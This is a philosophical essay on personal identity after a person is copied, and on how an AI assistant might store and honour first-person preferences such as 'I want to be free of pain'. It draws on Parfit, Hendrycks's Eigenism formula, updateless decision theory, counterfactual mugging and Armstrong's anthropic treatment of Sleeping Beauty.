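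When someone is restored from a backup, a thought they had can have no effect on any successor, even if there is only one. If Shriya was last backed up in March and decided in July to learn to sail, the restored Shriya has neither the intention nor any trace of it. But her memories from before March can still be traced to the original Shriya.

### How the causal accounts do on the five tests

Once Left and Right are forming their own wishes, each of the three links gives "I" a definite reference. The reference is less definite in Mara's wishes about the afternoon. The links to the thinker and to her body don't determine whose afternoon counts, and the link to whoever carries the effects no longer picks out one person after the fork.

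Left can refer to herself even if she doesn't notice the fork. She doesn't need to know about Right, just as Elwood didn't need to know his name. But on Velleman's account, if someone secretly copies Mara tonight, her thoughts about tomorrow no longer have a subject, although they seem no different from yesterday's. This is as hard to believe as the similar result for descriptions that must fit exactly one person.

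The causes of Mara's wish don't show which arrangement she would endorse. If the assistant can ask her before noon, Weber's point about detail suggests that it could describe a complete plan for each successor, such as the house for one and a flat near the river for the other. Mara could picture each life in turn and say whether she would accept the two plans together.

On the fourth test, copying Mara's "I" into the assistant is like moving the file offset alone, because the "I" would then refer to the assistant. The assistant could avoid this by recording whose thought it was. For a thought Left has at one o'clock, the record refers to Left. For a thought Mara had at eleven, it refers to Mara, not to either successor.

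The causal accounts give every copy an "I" of her own, but they contain no rule for how much weight each copy's wishes should get. On Velleman's account, copying could also weaken a person's claim, because someone who wanted to frustrate Mara could copy her and leave her earlier plans without a subject.

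## Caring about successors without asking which one is me

The accounts so far are all attempts to work out whom Mara's "I" picks out, which is difficult because two women have an equal claim to be her after noon. Parfit thinks she doesn't need to know. If each successor has everything that makes ordinary survival worth wanting, Mara has reason to care about both, whether or not either one is her.

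### An empty question

In *The Unimportance of Identity*, Parfit imagines a range of operations in which surgeons replace anywhere from none to all of his cells with exact duplicates. If they replace none, the person who wakes up is Parfit. If we say that replacing them all produces a mere Replica, then somewhere in between, a few extra cells would have to make the difference between Parfit and someone else, which is hard to believe. Nobody could find this borderline, because the patient would claim to be Parfit in every case.

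Parfit concludes that the question "would that person be me?" sometimes has no answer. On his view, which he calls Reductionism, a person's existence just consists in the existence of a body and a series of thoughts, experiences and other events. Once we know about those, there is nothing left to discover. Similarly, if we know that several trees are growing together on a hill, and then learn that they count as a "copse", we have only learned something about a word.

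Builes thought that "will it be me?" must have a definite answer when someone is going to be tortured. Parfit agrees that it seems to have one, but thinks it seems that way because we imagine two possibilities when there is only one course of events, which can be described in two ways. He says that the question would be a real one if we had souls, but that we have no good evidence that we do.

Still, a question about words can have practical importance. If the law protects copses, the owner of some trees will care whether they count as a copse. So Parfit also needs to show that nothing important depends on whether we call Left "Mara".

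### The argument from fission

Parfit's *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters* contains a fuller version of his argument about the man whose brain surgeons divide. Applied to Mara, it goes like this:

1. Mara would survive if surgeons moved her whole brain into a new body.
2. She would also survive if they transplanted only one half and destroyed the other.
3. If they transplant both halves, Mara's relation to Left is intrinsically the same as it would have been if Left had been the only successor. The same goes for Right.
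4. Left and Right are two people, so Mara can't be identical to both, and nothing makes her one and not the other. Her relation to each of them is therefore not identity.
5. Her relation to Left would have contained everything that matters if the other transplant had failed. It can't lose any of this just because the other transplant succeeded.
6. So Mara's relation to each successor contains everything that matters, and identity is not what matters.

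Lewis would reject step 4, since he thinks two people shared Mara's body all along. Someone else might say that Left and Right are one person with two bodies. Parfit replies that, after many years apart, they might play tennis without recognising each other, and we would then have to say that one person was playing against herself.

Gustafsson (2017), in *The unimportance of being any future person*, objects that the argument fails against the common-sense view as Parfit understands it, which is that what matters is being identical with *someone* alive at the later time. For example, Mara might be one of the two women even if it is unsettled which one she is. Gustafsson then develops a version of the argument meant to work against this view too.

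### The Branch Line

Parfit's conclusion is hardest to accept in a case from *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit 1984). Parfit imagines that he has often travelled to Mars using a machine that scans and destroys his body on Earth while another machine builds a Replica on Mars. This time, a new scanner leaves his body intact but damages his heart. He has a few days to live, and he can talk by video to his Replica, who has forty years left. The Replica promises to care for Parfit's wife and children and to finish his book, and Parfit admits that the Replica can finish it as well as he could.

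Parfit finds this only a little consoling, but argues that his prospect is about as good as ordinary survival. If the scanner had killed him at once, the Replica would have had the same relation to the man who pressed the button. In later remarks that Velleman quotes in *Persons in Prospect*, Parfit says a short overlap between the two lives makes little difference. But if the Replica had been living his own life for forty years, the dying man's prospect would be better than ordinary death but "not nearly as good as ordinary survival".

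Parfit admits that feeling this way would be difficult. Before he presses the button, he can look forward to life on Mars. Afterwards, he has to direct his concern back to the moment of the scan and then forward along the other branch. Parfit doesn't think this difficulty counts against his view, but Velleman does. The dying man and the Replica remember the same past, but neither can retain any trace of what happens to the other after the scan. On Velleman's account, neither can therefore think of the other as "me" in the direct way that matters for survival.

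Velleman also complains that Parfit confuses why we want to survive with what we want to preserve about ourselves. This seems right in the case of a writer who mainly wants his book to exist. He loses little by leaving it to a Replica, but he may still be afraid of dying on Friday.

### Memories or experience

Parfit argues that psychological connectedness and continuity matter, rather than identity. A later person is psychologically connected to an earlier one if, for example, she remembers the earlier one's experiences, carries out her intentions or still has her beliefs and desires. She is psychologically continuous with the earlier person if overlapping chains of such connections link them. So at eighty Mara might remember nothing about being six and still be continuous with that child.

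Weber instead thinks that what matters is phenomenal continuity, the continuing stream of consciousness that he requires for anticipation. He starts from the fact that only my own present pain has a special urgency for me. If Left's experiences continue Mara's stream, they will have the same urgency when they happen, so Mara should care about them now.

This concern doesn't depend on being able to picture the experiences. Someone born blind who will gain her sight tonight can't imagine what tomorrow will be like, but she should still care how it goes. Picturing the experiences isn't enough either. A man convinced that he is Joe Biden may reasonably, given what he believes, dread Biden's flu shot, but he has no actual reason for special concern about it.

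Parfit's and Weber's answers differ in some forks. Weber's continuity depends on the brain, so if surgeons divide Mara's brain, both successors can continue her stream. But if a machine builds two new brains from a scan, it is unclear whether either successor continues her stream, even if both have her whole psychology.

They also suit different wishes. After Weber's memory-erasing brain zap, the person who remained would feel any pain Mara had been dreading, but would not know how the novel was supposed to end. A Replica built from a scan could finish the novel, but on Weber's account Mara might have no special reason to dread the Replica's pain.

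### Identity after all, or nothing

Some philosophers accept that identity isn't what matters in survival but hold that at most one future individual can preserve what does matter, so a fork doesn't preserve it. Savage (2018), in *What Matters in Survival*, calls them "Parfitian singularists" and finds support for their view in several writers. Raymond Martin thinks it is nearly impossible to project yourself into a future with two candidates for being you. Christine Korsgaard's work suggests that planning presupposes a single future self who will carry out the plan, and Marya Schechtman's suggests that a life story needs a single protagonist. Susan Wolf asks how anyone could sensibly divide a person's property and obligations among several successors.

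These are good reasons to avoid forking, but it is less clear that they make forking anything like death. Suppose Mara will die unless surgeons successfully transplant one or both halves of her brain, and each transplant has an independent 70% chance of success. If they attempt only one transplant, she has a 70% chance of having exactly one successor. If they attempt both, that chance falls to 42%, but her chance of having at least one successor rises to 91%. If two successors were as bad as none, she should tell the surgeons to attempt only one. Most people would probably want them to attempt both. A singularist could reply that having two successors is better than death but worse than having one.

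Others defend identity itself. Lewis, whom Parfit quotes, held that what matters is "literally identity". In *Never forget where you came from*, Moore and Gottlieb sketch a different defence, on which identity may be a biological reality that holds up well across realistic life events, and a theory of rational concern need not also cover science fiction. They add that perhaps no machine could make an exact replica of a living body. This might be enough for human beings, but it doesn't help with digital minds, which are much easier to copy exactly.

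A more extreme view is that nothing justifies our special concern for our own future. Weber notes that Parfit thought there was a defensible argument for this, and that the philosopher Douglas Ehring has defended it at length. Parfit points out that natural selection would have given us this concern even if it were unjustified, so the fact that everyone has it does not show that it is justified. Even if the extreme view is true, Mara's assistant still has work to do, because people can want things for themselves without having a special reason to.

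### Eigenism

Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, turns the idea that what matters comes in degrees into a formula, meant for both AI systems and people. An agent with identity pattern u, made up of things such as memories, values and relationships, should value an outcome at

S_u = Σ c_u(i) · w(i)

Here w(i) is the wellbeing of being i, and c_u(i) is that being's connectedness to the pattern, from 0 to 1. An egoist gives herself a weight of 1 and everyone else 0, while a utilitarian gives everyone the same weight. Hendrycks thinks the right weights are somewhere in between.

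To calculate connectedness, Hendrycks divides the pattern into independent pieces of information, or "tiles", and splits the credit for each tile equally among everyone who carries it:

c_u(i) = (1/H(u)) · Σ H(X)/n(X)

The sum covers every tile X that i shares with the pattern. H(X) is the amount of information in the tile, n(X) is the number of beings that carry it, and H(u) is the information in the whole pattern.

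Suppose Mara's pattern contains 100 units of information, 60 of which only she carries. For simplicity, we give other people all the credit for the remaining 40. Before noon, her weight for herself is 0.60. (Hendrycks's illustrative estimate for a typical person is 0.577, with 0.093 for a spouse, based on inputs he describes as informed guesses.) Just after the fork, Left and Right each carry all 60 units, so they split the credit and each has a weight of 0.30.

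Suppose each woman's wellbeing is 10 without pain and 2 with it. If the assistant treats both women, the outcome is worth 0.30 × 10 + 0.30 × 10 = 6 to Mara. If it treats one, the outcome is worth 3.6, and if it treats neither, 1.2. Treating one woman is now better than treating neither, which improves on the strong reading of Mara's wish, where it was no better.

The formula would also give 0.60 × 2 = 1.2 if Mara had stayed in pain without forking. So under this formula, forking someone in pain makes the outcome no worse, even though two people now suffer. A thousand identical copies in agony would count for no more than one. Anyone who agrees with Bostrom and Shulman that two runs of a mind produce twice as much experience should find this hard to accept.

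Ten years later, Left and Right have each forgotten some of what Mara carried. Suppose that, of the original 60 units, 25 survive only in Left, 10 only in Right and 20 in both. Left has also gained 15 new units that nobody else carries, and Right has gained 30. If we again give other people the credit for 40 units of each woman's pattern, the weights are:

| Whose pattern, and when | Weight for Left | Weight for Right |
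|---|---|---|
| Mara's, just after the fork | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Mara's, ten years later | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Left's own, ten years later | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Right's own, ten years later | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Left has forgotten a quarter of what was distinctive about Mara, but Left's weight in Mara's pattern has gone up because Right has forgotten even more. Right's forgetting makes Left's wellbeing count for more here, whereas on Velleman's account it could make Mara's plans be about Left.

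Suppose living in the house adds 4 points of wellbeing. Just after the fork, Left's pattern is still almost the same as Mara's. If Left followed the formula, she would value the house at 0.30 × 4 = 1.2 whether she or Right got it. Ten years later, she would value it at 2.0 for herself and 0.4 for Right. But Left actually wants the house for herself from the moment she wakes up. The formula therefore doesn't describe what she wants, though it may be a good guide to what she *ought* to care about.

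### Copies with the same commitments

Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026), in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, make a related proposal about interests. They define a functional self by four components that work together to guide behaviour:

- attributing things to oneself
- autobiographical memory
- a model of oneself, together with beliefs
- goals and evaluations

Two systems have the same functional self to the degree that these contents are similar and play similar causal roles. How a system came to have them makes no difference. If someone wrote an agent's memories into another system in different words, that system would have the same functional self as the agent, provided the contents and their roles were equivalent. A system with a copy of the agent's personality but not its memories would not have the same functional self.

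On this account, Left and Right are separate holders of interests, but they start with the same ones, because interests with the same content are the same interest. If what is good for someone depends on her goals and commitments, then deleting one copy need not frustrate any interest, as long as the other continues. The potential harm from deleting one grows as the copies diverge.

This works well for Mara's wish that the river stay clean, since either woman can keep working for it, but badly for the house, which Left and Right both want and can't both have. Yoshizawa and Kanai allow an exception when an agent is committed to continuing its own particular realization, and they say that copies may count separately if welfare depends on experience. But first-person preferences often concern the particular individual who has them, so cases like the house may be common.

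### How deathlike is losing a duplicate?

Schwitzgebel, in *New in Draft*, returns to Shriya, the AI person restored from a backup, and imagines that she duplicates herself while still alive. If the duplicate dies the next day, her death seems much less tragic than an ordinary one. But if the duplicate has spent years raising a child while the original worked in a laboratory, the loss is far greater. According to Schwitzgebel, we can either keep a sharp line between living and dying and accept that many deaths will matter much less than we are used to, or preserve death's significance by treating it as a matter of degree.

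A death may be more deathlike the more the person who dies differs from whoever remains. Yoshizawa and Kanai's account and Hendrycks's comparison of deleting redundant copies to closing browser tabs suggest something similar. But Schwitzgebel also imagines two duplicates who split twenty years ago and have lived almost identical lives in parallel virtual worlds. They differ very little, but each has known different people. If one of them dies and leaves a spouse, the spouse loved that one in particular and would not get her back by meeting the other.

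The duplicates' own attitudes might matter too. Schwitzgebel borrows an idea from the economist Robin Hanson, in which you make a thousand copies of yourself to think over a hard decision, then let them vanish after they report back. The copies might despair, or they might not mind because they think of themselves as temporary versions of someone who carries on. Schwitzgebel wonders whether not minding would show that they failed to appreciate their own worth. An assistant acting on preferences would treat copies who despaired very differently from copies who didn't mind, even if both were equally similar to the original.

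### Who sets the weights?

Mara's wish to be the one who finishes her novel is a problem for all these views. Parfit could tell her that Right finishing it is about as good as finishing it herself. She might agree that Right would write the same ending and still want to be the one who writes it. We could try to capture this by assigning extra wellbeing to a successor who finishes the novel alone. The sum would then favour letting one successor do so, but we still wouldn't know whether that was what Mara wanted. Parfit's view gives her a reason to care less about who "I" is, but she may not accept it.

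A wish to have no duplicates is even harder to accommodate. If Mara values being the only person with her memories, a fork frustrates that wish however well both successors do. An assistant that told her she had survived twice would not be addressing her wish.

We also have to decide how much each kind of connection counts. Parfit came to think that features count for more if a person values them in herself or if they distinguish her from others. Hendrycks leaves open whether connectedness should cover all information or only psychological information. Suppose Right kept all Mara's memories but lost her kindness, while Left forgot ten years but stayed kind. Right could score higher on a measure of information, though Mara might care much more about Left.

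If Mara sets the weights, they will fit her preferences better, but the formula will only record how much she cares about each successor. If the assistant sets them, it decides whose wellbeing counts most. The successors could set them instead, but the table shows how far apart they could be after ten years.

### The five tests without identity

Once someone has set the weights, the view gives a definite value to every outcome, both before and after the fork. That value measures how good the outcome is, but it doesn't determine whether Mara's wish to finish the novel came true.

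Mara has reason to care about both successors even if no one notices the fork, and a hidden copy in agony makes the outcome worse without anyone having to ask whether the copy is Mara. Under Hendrycks's formula, though, a hidden copy would halve the weight of the woman everyone knows, from 0.60 to 0.30, and leave her husband's unchanged, so an assistant that didn't know about the copy would miscalculate.

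Mara would probably endorse what the view recommends about pain, since she has reason to dread pain on either branch. She might reject what it recommends about the novel. In general, she is more likely to accept the results if she chose the weights.

An assistant can hold Mara's preference without "I" coming to mean the assistant if it evaluates outcomes using Mara's pattern. But Hendrycks also hopes that AI systems will protect people because a shared history makes those people part of the AI's *own* pattern. Such an assistant would weigh Left and Right by their connection to itself. If Left kept talking to it every day and Right moved away, it would come to favour Left, whatever Mara had wanted.

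Under Hendrycks's formula, copies share credit, so copying alone can't increase the total weight of Mara's successors, but it can change each successor's share. If Left made nine copies of herself just after noon, each of the eleven women would have a weight of about 0.055. Left and her copies would together have about 0.55, and Right's weight would fall from 0.30 to 0.055.

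## Why selfish preferences can conflict across a copying event

At eleven, before she is copied, Mara has reason to care about both of the women who will wake up after noon. By one o'clock, one of them, Left, mostly wants good things for herself. When these preferences conflict, the assistant has to decide whether to serve the one Mara had before the copying or the ones her successors have now.

The computer engineer Wei Dai describes a simple conflict in the discussion of his post *Where do selfish values come from?* An egoist is about to be copied. One of the copies will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist wants the chooser to give the other copy two units. But if the chooser is still an egoist, it will take the one unit for itself.

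| Who is judging | Chooser keeps 1 | Chooser gives 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mara, adding up both successors' pleasure | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| Mara, if she thinks she is equally likely to be either successor | ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½ | ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1 |
| The chooser, after the fork | 1 | 0 |

Noonan would reject the second row because he thinks Mara can't yet ask which successor she will be, but the first row ranks the options the same way. Mara and the chooser disagree only about whose pleasure counts. They agree on all the facts, including that giving produces twice as much pleasure.

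Left and Right didn't mind who got the house when they were in matching rooms and neither knew which one she was, but the same ignorance doesn't help here. The chooser may not know whether she is Left or Right, but she knows that she is the one choosing. Dai (2002), in *SSA and game theory*, made a similar point about two prisoners who have forgotten which one they are. If both cooperate, each serves one year, and if both defect, each serves five. If only one defects, he serves three months and the other serves ten years. A prisoner who expects the other to cooperate will serve one year if he cooperates and three months if he defects, whichever prisoner he is. So a selfish prisoner still has a reason to defect.

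An agent is reflectively consistent if its own values would not lead it to change those values or how it decides. Mara is not, because at eleven she would like to change how the chooser will decide. Armstrong (2017) warns in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* that outsiders may be able to exploit agents whose preferences change predictably. For example, a locksmith could charge Mara a quarter of a unit for a device that forces the chooser to give, then charge the chooser another quarter for the key. The chooser would keep her one unit, as she would have without the locksmith, but she and Mara would have paid half a unit between them.

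### Three designs for a selfish agent

Wei Dai asks how anyone could build an agent that cares about itself, and describes three designs:

- **Perception:** the agent's utility depends only on what it perceives. His example is AIXI, a theoretical ideal agent that acts to maximise the rewards it receives.
- **Description:** the agent has a fixed utility function over ways the world could be, which includes a detailed description of the agent from the moment of its creation.
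- **Narrowing:** the agent starts out caring about everyone. Each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't observed the same thing.

The narrowing design fits Mara's case surprisingly well. At eleven, Mara cares about both successors because both will remember everything she has observed so far. Left and Right still care about each other as long as their rooms match. But if the assistant offers Left the choice, Left stops caring about Right because she has observed something that Right hasn't.

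An agent avoids this change if her preferences use a fixed description of the person she wants to benefit. If the description is "whoever continues Mara's mind", it covers both women, whether it is applied before or after noon, so Mara wants the chooser to give and the chooser agrees. If it is "the woman who wakes in the left-hand room", Mara wants Left to keep the unit, and Left does. Either description keeps the preferences consistent across the copying, though the two lead to opposite choices.

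Wei Dai concludes that only the description design is reflectively consistent. But he thinks human selfishness can't have begun that way, because we aren't born with detailed descriptions of ourselves. Perhaps we are perception or narrowing agents, or perhaps we used to be and have since turned ourselves into description agents.

The file-offset comparison was meant to address this problem, since a goal that points to whoever has it doesn't need to describe that person. But after copying, each successor's pointer would refer to herself, so the conflict would return.

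### Paying Omega

Wei Dai's main evidence against the perception and narrowing designs is the counterfactual mugging puzzle. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, Vladimir Nesov introduced it in March 2009. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Omega, an honest and extremely good predictor, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that you would have paid on tails. Omega now tells you that the coin landed tails and asks for the $100.

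Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth

½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950

Being someone who refuses to pay gains you nothing. After the coin lands tails, paying costs you $100 and gets you nothing in return. You would have wanted to commit in advance to paying, but you only learned about the game after the coin had landed.

A narrowing agent refuses to pay, because once it has seen tails it no longer cares about a version of itself that saw heads. The perception design is harder to assess. One commenter on Wei Dai's post considers a simplified AIXI that initially gives each result a probability of one half. Once it learns that the coin landed tails, it gives tails a probability of one, and paying looks like a pure loss. Other commenters doubt that we can pose the puzzle to the full AIXI, because AIXI considers only worlds that a computer could simulate. No computer could simulate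 AIXI, so none of those worlds can contain it.

Wei Dai thought people might accept his copying example more easily than counterfactual mugging. This seems right, because the chooser's gift goes to a woman who actually exists, in the next room, whereas in counterfactual mugging Omega asks you to pay for the sake of someone who might have existed.

### Choosing for every copy at once

The two most common decision theories don't solve the puzzle. Causal decision theory recommends the act that will cause the best results, and evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best evidence of good results. *Updateless Decision Theory* explains that both recommend refusing to pay once Omega asks, although both would recommend agreeing beforehand to pay.

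Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* proposed an alternative that became known as updateless decision theory. Dai asks us to imagine being a program, S, that receives all its memories and sensations as an input, X, and must return an output. The program has a list of possible worlds. It finds every place in them where something runs S on X, or where something else depends on what S would return. It then picks the output with the best expected result across the whole list.

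The program keeps a world on the list even after its observations have ruled that world out. *Another attempt to explain UDT* describes this idea as "You're all your copies at once." In counterfactual mugging, returning "pay" loses $100 in one world and makes Omega hand over $10,000 in the other, so the program pays.

If Mara and her successors decided this way, the chooser would compare two rules, "give when offered" and "keep when offered". By Mara's original standard, the first is worth 2 and the second is worth 1, so the chooser would give.

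A selfish chooser may ask why she should still use Mara's standard. This is easier to answer if both women get the choice. If both keep, each gets 1, and if both give, each gets 2. Left would still get one more unit by keeping, whatever Right did. But two women who are exactly alike will probably make the same choice, and each does better if both give than if both keep, even by her own selfish standard. If only one woman has the choice, giving leaves her one unit worse off.

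An updateless agent can value its copies unequally, but it must fix their weights in advance. Suppose Mara gives Left a weight of 0.7 and Right a weight of 0.3, and Left can either keep one unit or give Right two. Keeping is worth 0.7 and giving is worth 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, so Mara wants Left to keep the unit. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, keeping is worth 0.6 and giving is worth 0.8, so Mara wants Left to give. In both cases, Left will agree with Mara if Left still uses the same weights. The conflict arises only if the weight shifts to whichever of the two is choosing.

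The theory doesn't specify which weights Mara should fix. *Understanding Deutsch's probability in a deterministic multiverse* finds the same gap in Parfit's view. On that view, a person should care about all their successors, but it doesn't specify how to weigh one against another or how to compare acts that would produce different numbers of them.

Impersonal preferences can also produce a conflict, so the "I" in selfish preferences isn't required for one. Suppose Mara wants money only to clean up the river, a preference that doesn't refer to her, and Omega offers her its usual deal. Before the toss, a policy of paying adds $4,950 to the cleanup on average. After tails, paying takes $100 away from it. If she updates on the result and considers only the world she is now in, she will refuse to pay.

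### Sleeping Beauty's coupon

Armstrong uses a similar approach to work out how copies should bet. His main example is the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which researchers put a woman to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday without telling her the day. If the coin landed heads, they let her sleep after that. If it landed tails, they give her a drug that makes her forget Monday, then wake her again on Tuesday. Her two wakings after tails are like two copies in matching rooms. In another version, a machine creates either one person or two, in identical rooms.

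"Halfers" say that when Beauty wakes, she should assign a probability of 1/2 to the coin having landed heads, because she always knew she would wake up and has learned nothing new. "Thirders" say 1/3, because she might be in any of three situations that she can't tell apart, and only one of them follows heads.

Armstrong thinks probability is the wrong tool here, and instead asks what Beauty should do. Each time she wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. What is the most she should pay for it?

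The most she will pay for a coupon depends partly on whether she counts both purchases after tails. A thirder who counts only the purchase in front of her will pay up to 2/3 of a pound. So will a halfer who counts both purchases. A thirder who counts both will pay up to 4/5 of a pound, and at that price she would lose an average of 20p per run of the experiment.

Arguments about sure losses also depend on how Beauty makes decisions. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) describes a game that, under evidential decision theory, a halfer will refuse, while a thirder will accept and be certain to lose. But Abramowitz (2025), in *Sleeping Kelly*, argues that if Beauty uses the betting strategy that is best in the long run, she can be led into a sure loss only if she is a halfer. So we probably cannot tell from bets alone which probability is right.

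Armstrong instead starts on Sunday, when Beauty knows that her future selves will all name the same price, x. Suppose she adds up their welfare. After tails, she gains 1 − x twice, and after heads she loses x once. Her expected gain is

½ × 2(1 − x) + ½ × (−x) = 1 − (3/2)x

This is positive if x is less than 2/3.

Now suppose she treats the wakings as separate people and cares about their average welfare. After tails, two people each gain 1 − x, so the average gain is also 1 − x:

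½ × (1 − x) + ½ × (−x) = ½ − x

She should then pay no more than 1/2.

Someone who adds up the payoffs to her copies will bet like a thirder, and someone who averages them will bet like a halfer, even if they agree about the coin and everything else in the experiment. The averager's price also depends on whom she includes in the average. It rises from 1/2 to 4/7 if she includes one person outside the experiment, and to about 0.65 if she includes ten. It approaches 2/3 as the number of outsiders grows.

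Armstrong applies Sunday's calculation to Monday's decision by assuming that an agent can commit herself to a future choice, unless her later self forgets the commitment or has different preferences. He adds that the history of a problem shouldn't change the right answer, so people whom the machine creates without a Sunday self should choose as they would if someone had existed beforehand to plan for them.

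Left and Right won't stay identical for long, so Armstrong's method for agents who differ is also relevant. A "linking", in his terms, is a restriction on what two agents can jointly decide, and it is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both agents believe it. For example, if two identical agents both believe they will choose alike, they will. An agent who follows anthropic decision theory, Armstrong's proposal, accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same. She then picks the best option given that linking, using ordinary probabilities for the coin. Armstrong says that agents who differ may also disagree about how to divide the gains from cooperating, but he leaves that problem aside.

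### Two kinds of selfishness

So far Beauty has cared about all her wakings. If she cares only about herself, we have to define selfishness, which Armstrong finds considerably harder than defining altruism. He compares selfish copies to two nationalists who both believe "my country right or wrong" but live in different countries.

Armstrong distinguishes two versions of selfishness by imagining that the machine can create two otherwise identical women, called Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. On heads, it creates only one of them, and each woman is equally likely to be the one created. On tails, it creates both. The table gives the value to Sleeping Beauty if everyone who exists buys a coupon for x.

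| World | Probability | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Sleeping Beauty exists | ¼ | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | ¼ | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | ½ | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| Expected value | | ½ − ¾x | ½ − x |
| Highest price worth paying | | 2/3 | 1/2 |

When both women exist, neither a physically selfish agent nor a psychologically selfish one cares about the other woman. They differ only in the second row, where Sleeping Beauty doesn't exist. If Sleeping Beauty is physically selfish, Snow White's loss doesn't matter to her. If she is psychologically selfish, she cares about whichever woman exists, because that woman has her mind.

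In an ordinary life, these two kinds of selfishness would hardly ever lead to different choices, so someone could be selfish for decades without showing which kind she was. Armstrong suggests inferring a useful concept of identity from people's preferences, rather than the other way around, as is usual.

Armstrong's results about selfish agents are also less secure than his others. Selfish copies have different preferences, so his assumption about commitment doesn't cover them. He needs a further principle, that two problems should get the same answer if the agents' choices are linked in the same way and the outcomes are worth the same to each agent. A causal decision theorist could object that this principle relies on evidential reasoning. Armstrong replies that selfish agents could treat it as a deal, since each would want the others to follow it.

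An even narrower selfishness would be concern only for "me", not for anyone who merely resembles me. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) discusses this for Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills boxes according to what it expects you to take. If it predicts by simulating you, you might be the simulation. A purely selfish simulation would have no stake in the choice, because only the real person gets the contents of the boxes. The paper objects that who I am changes minute by minute, so such selfishness would also rule out caring about my own future. But this objection doesn't give Left a reason to care about Right. Left can care about her own later self because that later self will continue Left's life, and Right won't.

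### Freezing or rewinding

Suppose Left realises that her values have narrowed and may narrow again. Wei Dai thinks an AI with the narrowing design would freeze its current values and become a description agent. It would do this because it would judge any further change by its current values, which would be better satisfied if they stayed fixed.

People don't have to reason like this. A person might decide that she was wrong to let her observations change whom she cared about, and try to restore her earlier values. If she went back to the values she had before her first observation, she would care about everyone and would no longer be selfish. Wei Dai also considers keeping our present way of deciding, perhaps because we value having one that isn't too alien. He doesn't know which option is right.

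If Left freezes her values at one o'clock, she will keep the unit of pleasure. If she later forks herself, her successors may avoid this kind of conflict with each other, but Right still gets nothing. If she instead rewinds her values to eleven, she will give Right the two units. If she rewinds them to birth, she will also give Right the units, but she would do the same for a stranger. Rewinding to eleven best fits the idea that she owes something to Mara, but the argument for rewinding gives her no reason to stop there.

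Wei Dai was still undecided in 2024, when he commented on Anthony DiGiovanni's post *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*. He imagines DiGiovanni resolving to become updateless one day, using his current beliefs. When that day comes, DiGiovanni might reflect that he would have made the same resolution at fifteen if he had known about the idea. Wei Dai asks why he shouldn't then act as if he had. DiGiovanni answers that a hypothetical earlier self's point of view isn't his own, so he has no mistake to correct. Another commenter asks whether we would want our ten-year-old selves to have had the power to fix our values forever.

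### Mara's preference or her successors'

DiGiovanni's answer works less well for Left, because Mara's point of view at eleven wasn't hypothetical. If Mara knew about the choice in advance, Left remembers why she wanted the chooser to give.

But remembering a wish is different from having made a promise. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* suggests that these puzzles are about something like "cooperating with your past self", which it treats as separate from decision theory. If that is right, Left can want the unit for herself and still have a reason to give it up. The strength of that reason may depend on whether Mara actually committed herself or only would have if asked.

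The philosopher Brian Hedden rejects even this tie to the past. In a passage quoted in the discussion of DiGiovanni's post, he points out that separate people can predictably bring about a result that is bad for all of them without anyone being irrational. He thinks the same is true of one person at different times. The claim is controversial for ordinary lives, since we normally expect people to stick to their plans. It is much easier to accept for Left and Right, who on most views are separate people by one o'clock. Left may be ungenerous if she keeps the unit, but it is hard to call her irrational.

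Research on games with imperfect recall, in which players forget some of what they knew, seems to favour Mara's side. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) compares two ways of measuring what a player would gain by changing her choice at some point in a game. Suppose she would gain 1 by changing her choice at a point she has only a tiny chance, ε, of reaching. Her incentive to change is 1 if measured from that point on, but only ε if measured from before the game. According to the paper, AI and team agents should use the second measure because they should be trying to improve the result of the game as a whole.

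This makes sense for a team whose members all want the same result. Abramowitz finds that Beauty's best betting strategy is the same whether she chooses it before the experiment or on waking. In his version, the two wakings don't compete because she is trying to increase her wealth. Left and Right also want the same result when they both want the river to be clean, so the assistant can follow Mara's plan without going against either of them. But they want different results when the choice is between one unit of pleasure for Left and two for Right.

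The instability therefore shows that Mara's preference for "good things for me" was ambiguous. When a person has only one future, caring about whoever continues her and caring about whoever she turns out to be lead to the same choices. After noon they lead to different choices, and nothing Mara wanted before then settles which she meant. This doesn't make Left's present wish any less real, or show that there is something wrong with wanting things for oneself. The conflict depends on whether an agent keeps its original standard or adopts a new one after each observation. An agent with fixed weights can favour one successor without conflict, while an agent that cares only about the river can have the conflict even though it isn't selfish.

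If Mara knows about the fork, she can act on this at eleven by telling the assistant what the chooser should do. Armstrong thinks agents who can change their own definition of selfishness will want to, and Mara has an obvious reason to, since the gift doubles her successors' total pleasure. Following her instruction would then serve a preference she really had, though the chooser would be worse off.

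If someone copies Mara in her sleep, she never forms a view about the chooser. The assistant could still try to work out what she would have wanted the night before, but it would then need a reason to go by what she would have wanted that night rather than at fifteen.

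## How an assistant can hold another person's first-person preference

When Mara says "I want to be free of pain", her assistant has to store that preference in a form it can still act on after she is copied at noon. If it stored her exact words, "I" would refer to the assistant, and it would look after its own comfort. Her name will no longer identify just one woman by then, and a description may fit both women or neither.

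The assistant could instead keep Mara's wish as she expressed it and record that it is hers. But that assumes an AI can learn what someone wants for herself without coming to want the same thing for itself.

### Three readings of "we care about humans"

Phil Goetz, who writes about AI on internet forums, sees a problem here for human values in general. He imagines an AI that uses inverse reinforcement learning, a technique for working out people's goals from their behaviour. The AI notices that people care about human suffering. Goetz thinks it could represent what a person cares about in three ways:

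- De re: `care-about(me*, humans)`
- De dicto: `∀X (f(X) → care-about(me*, X))`
- De se: `care-about(me*, we*)`

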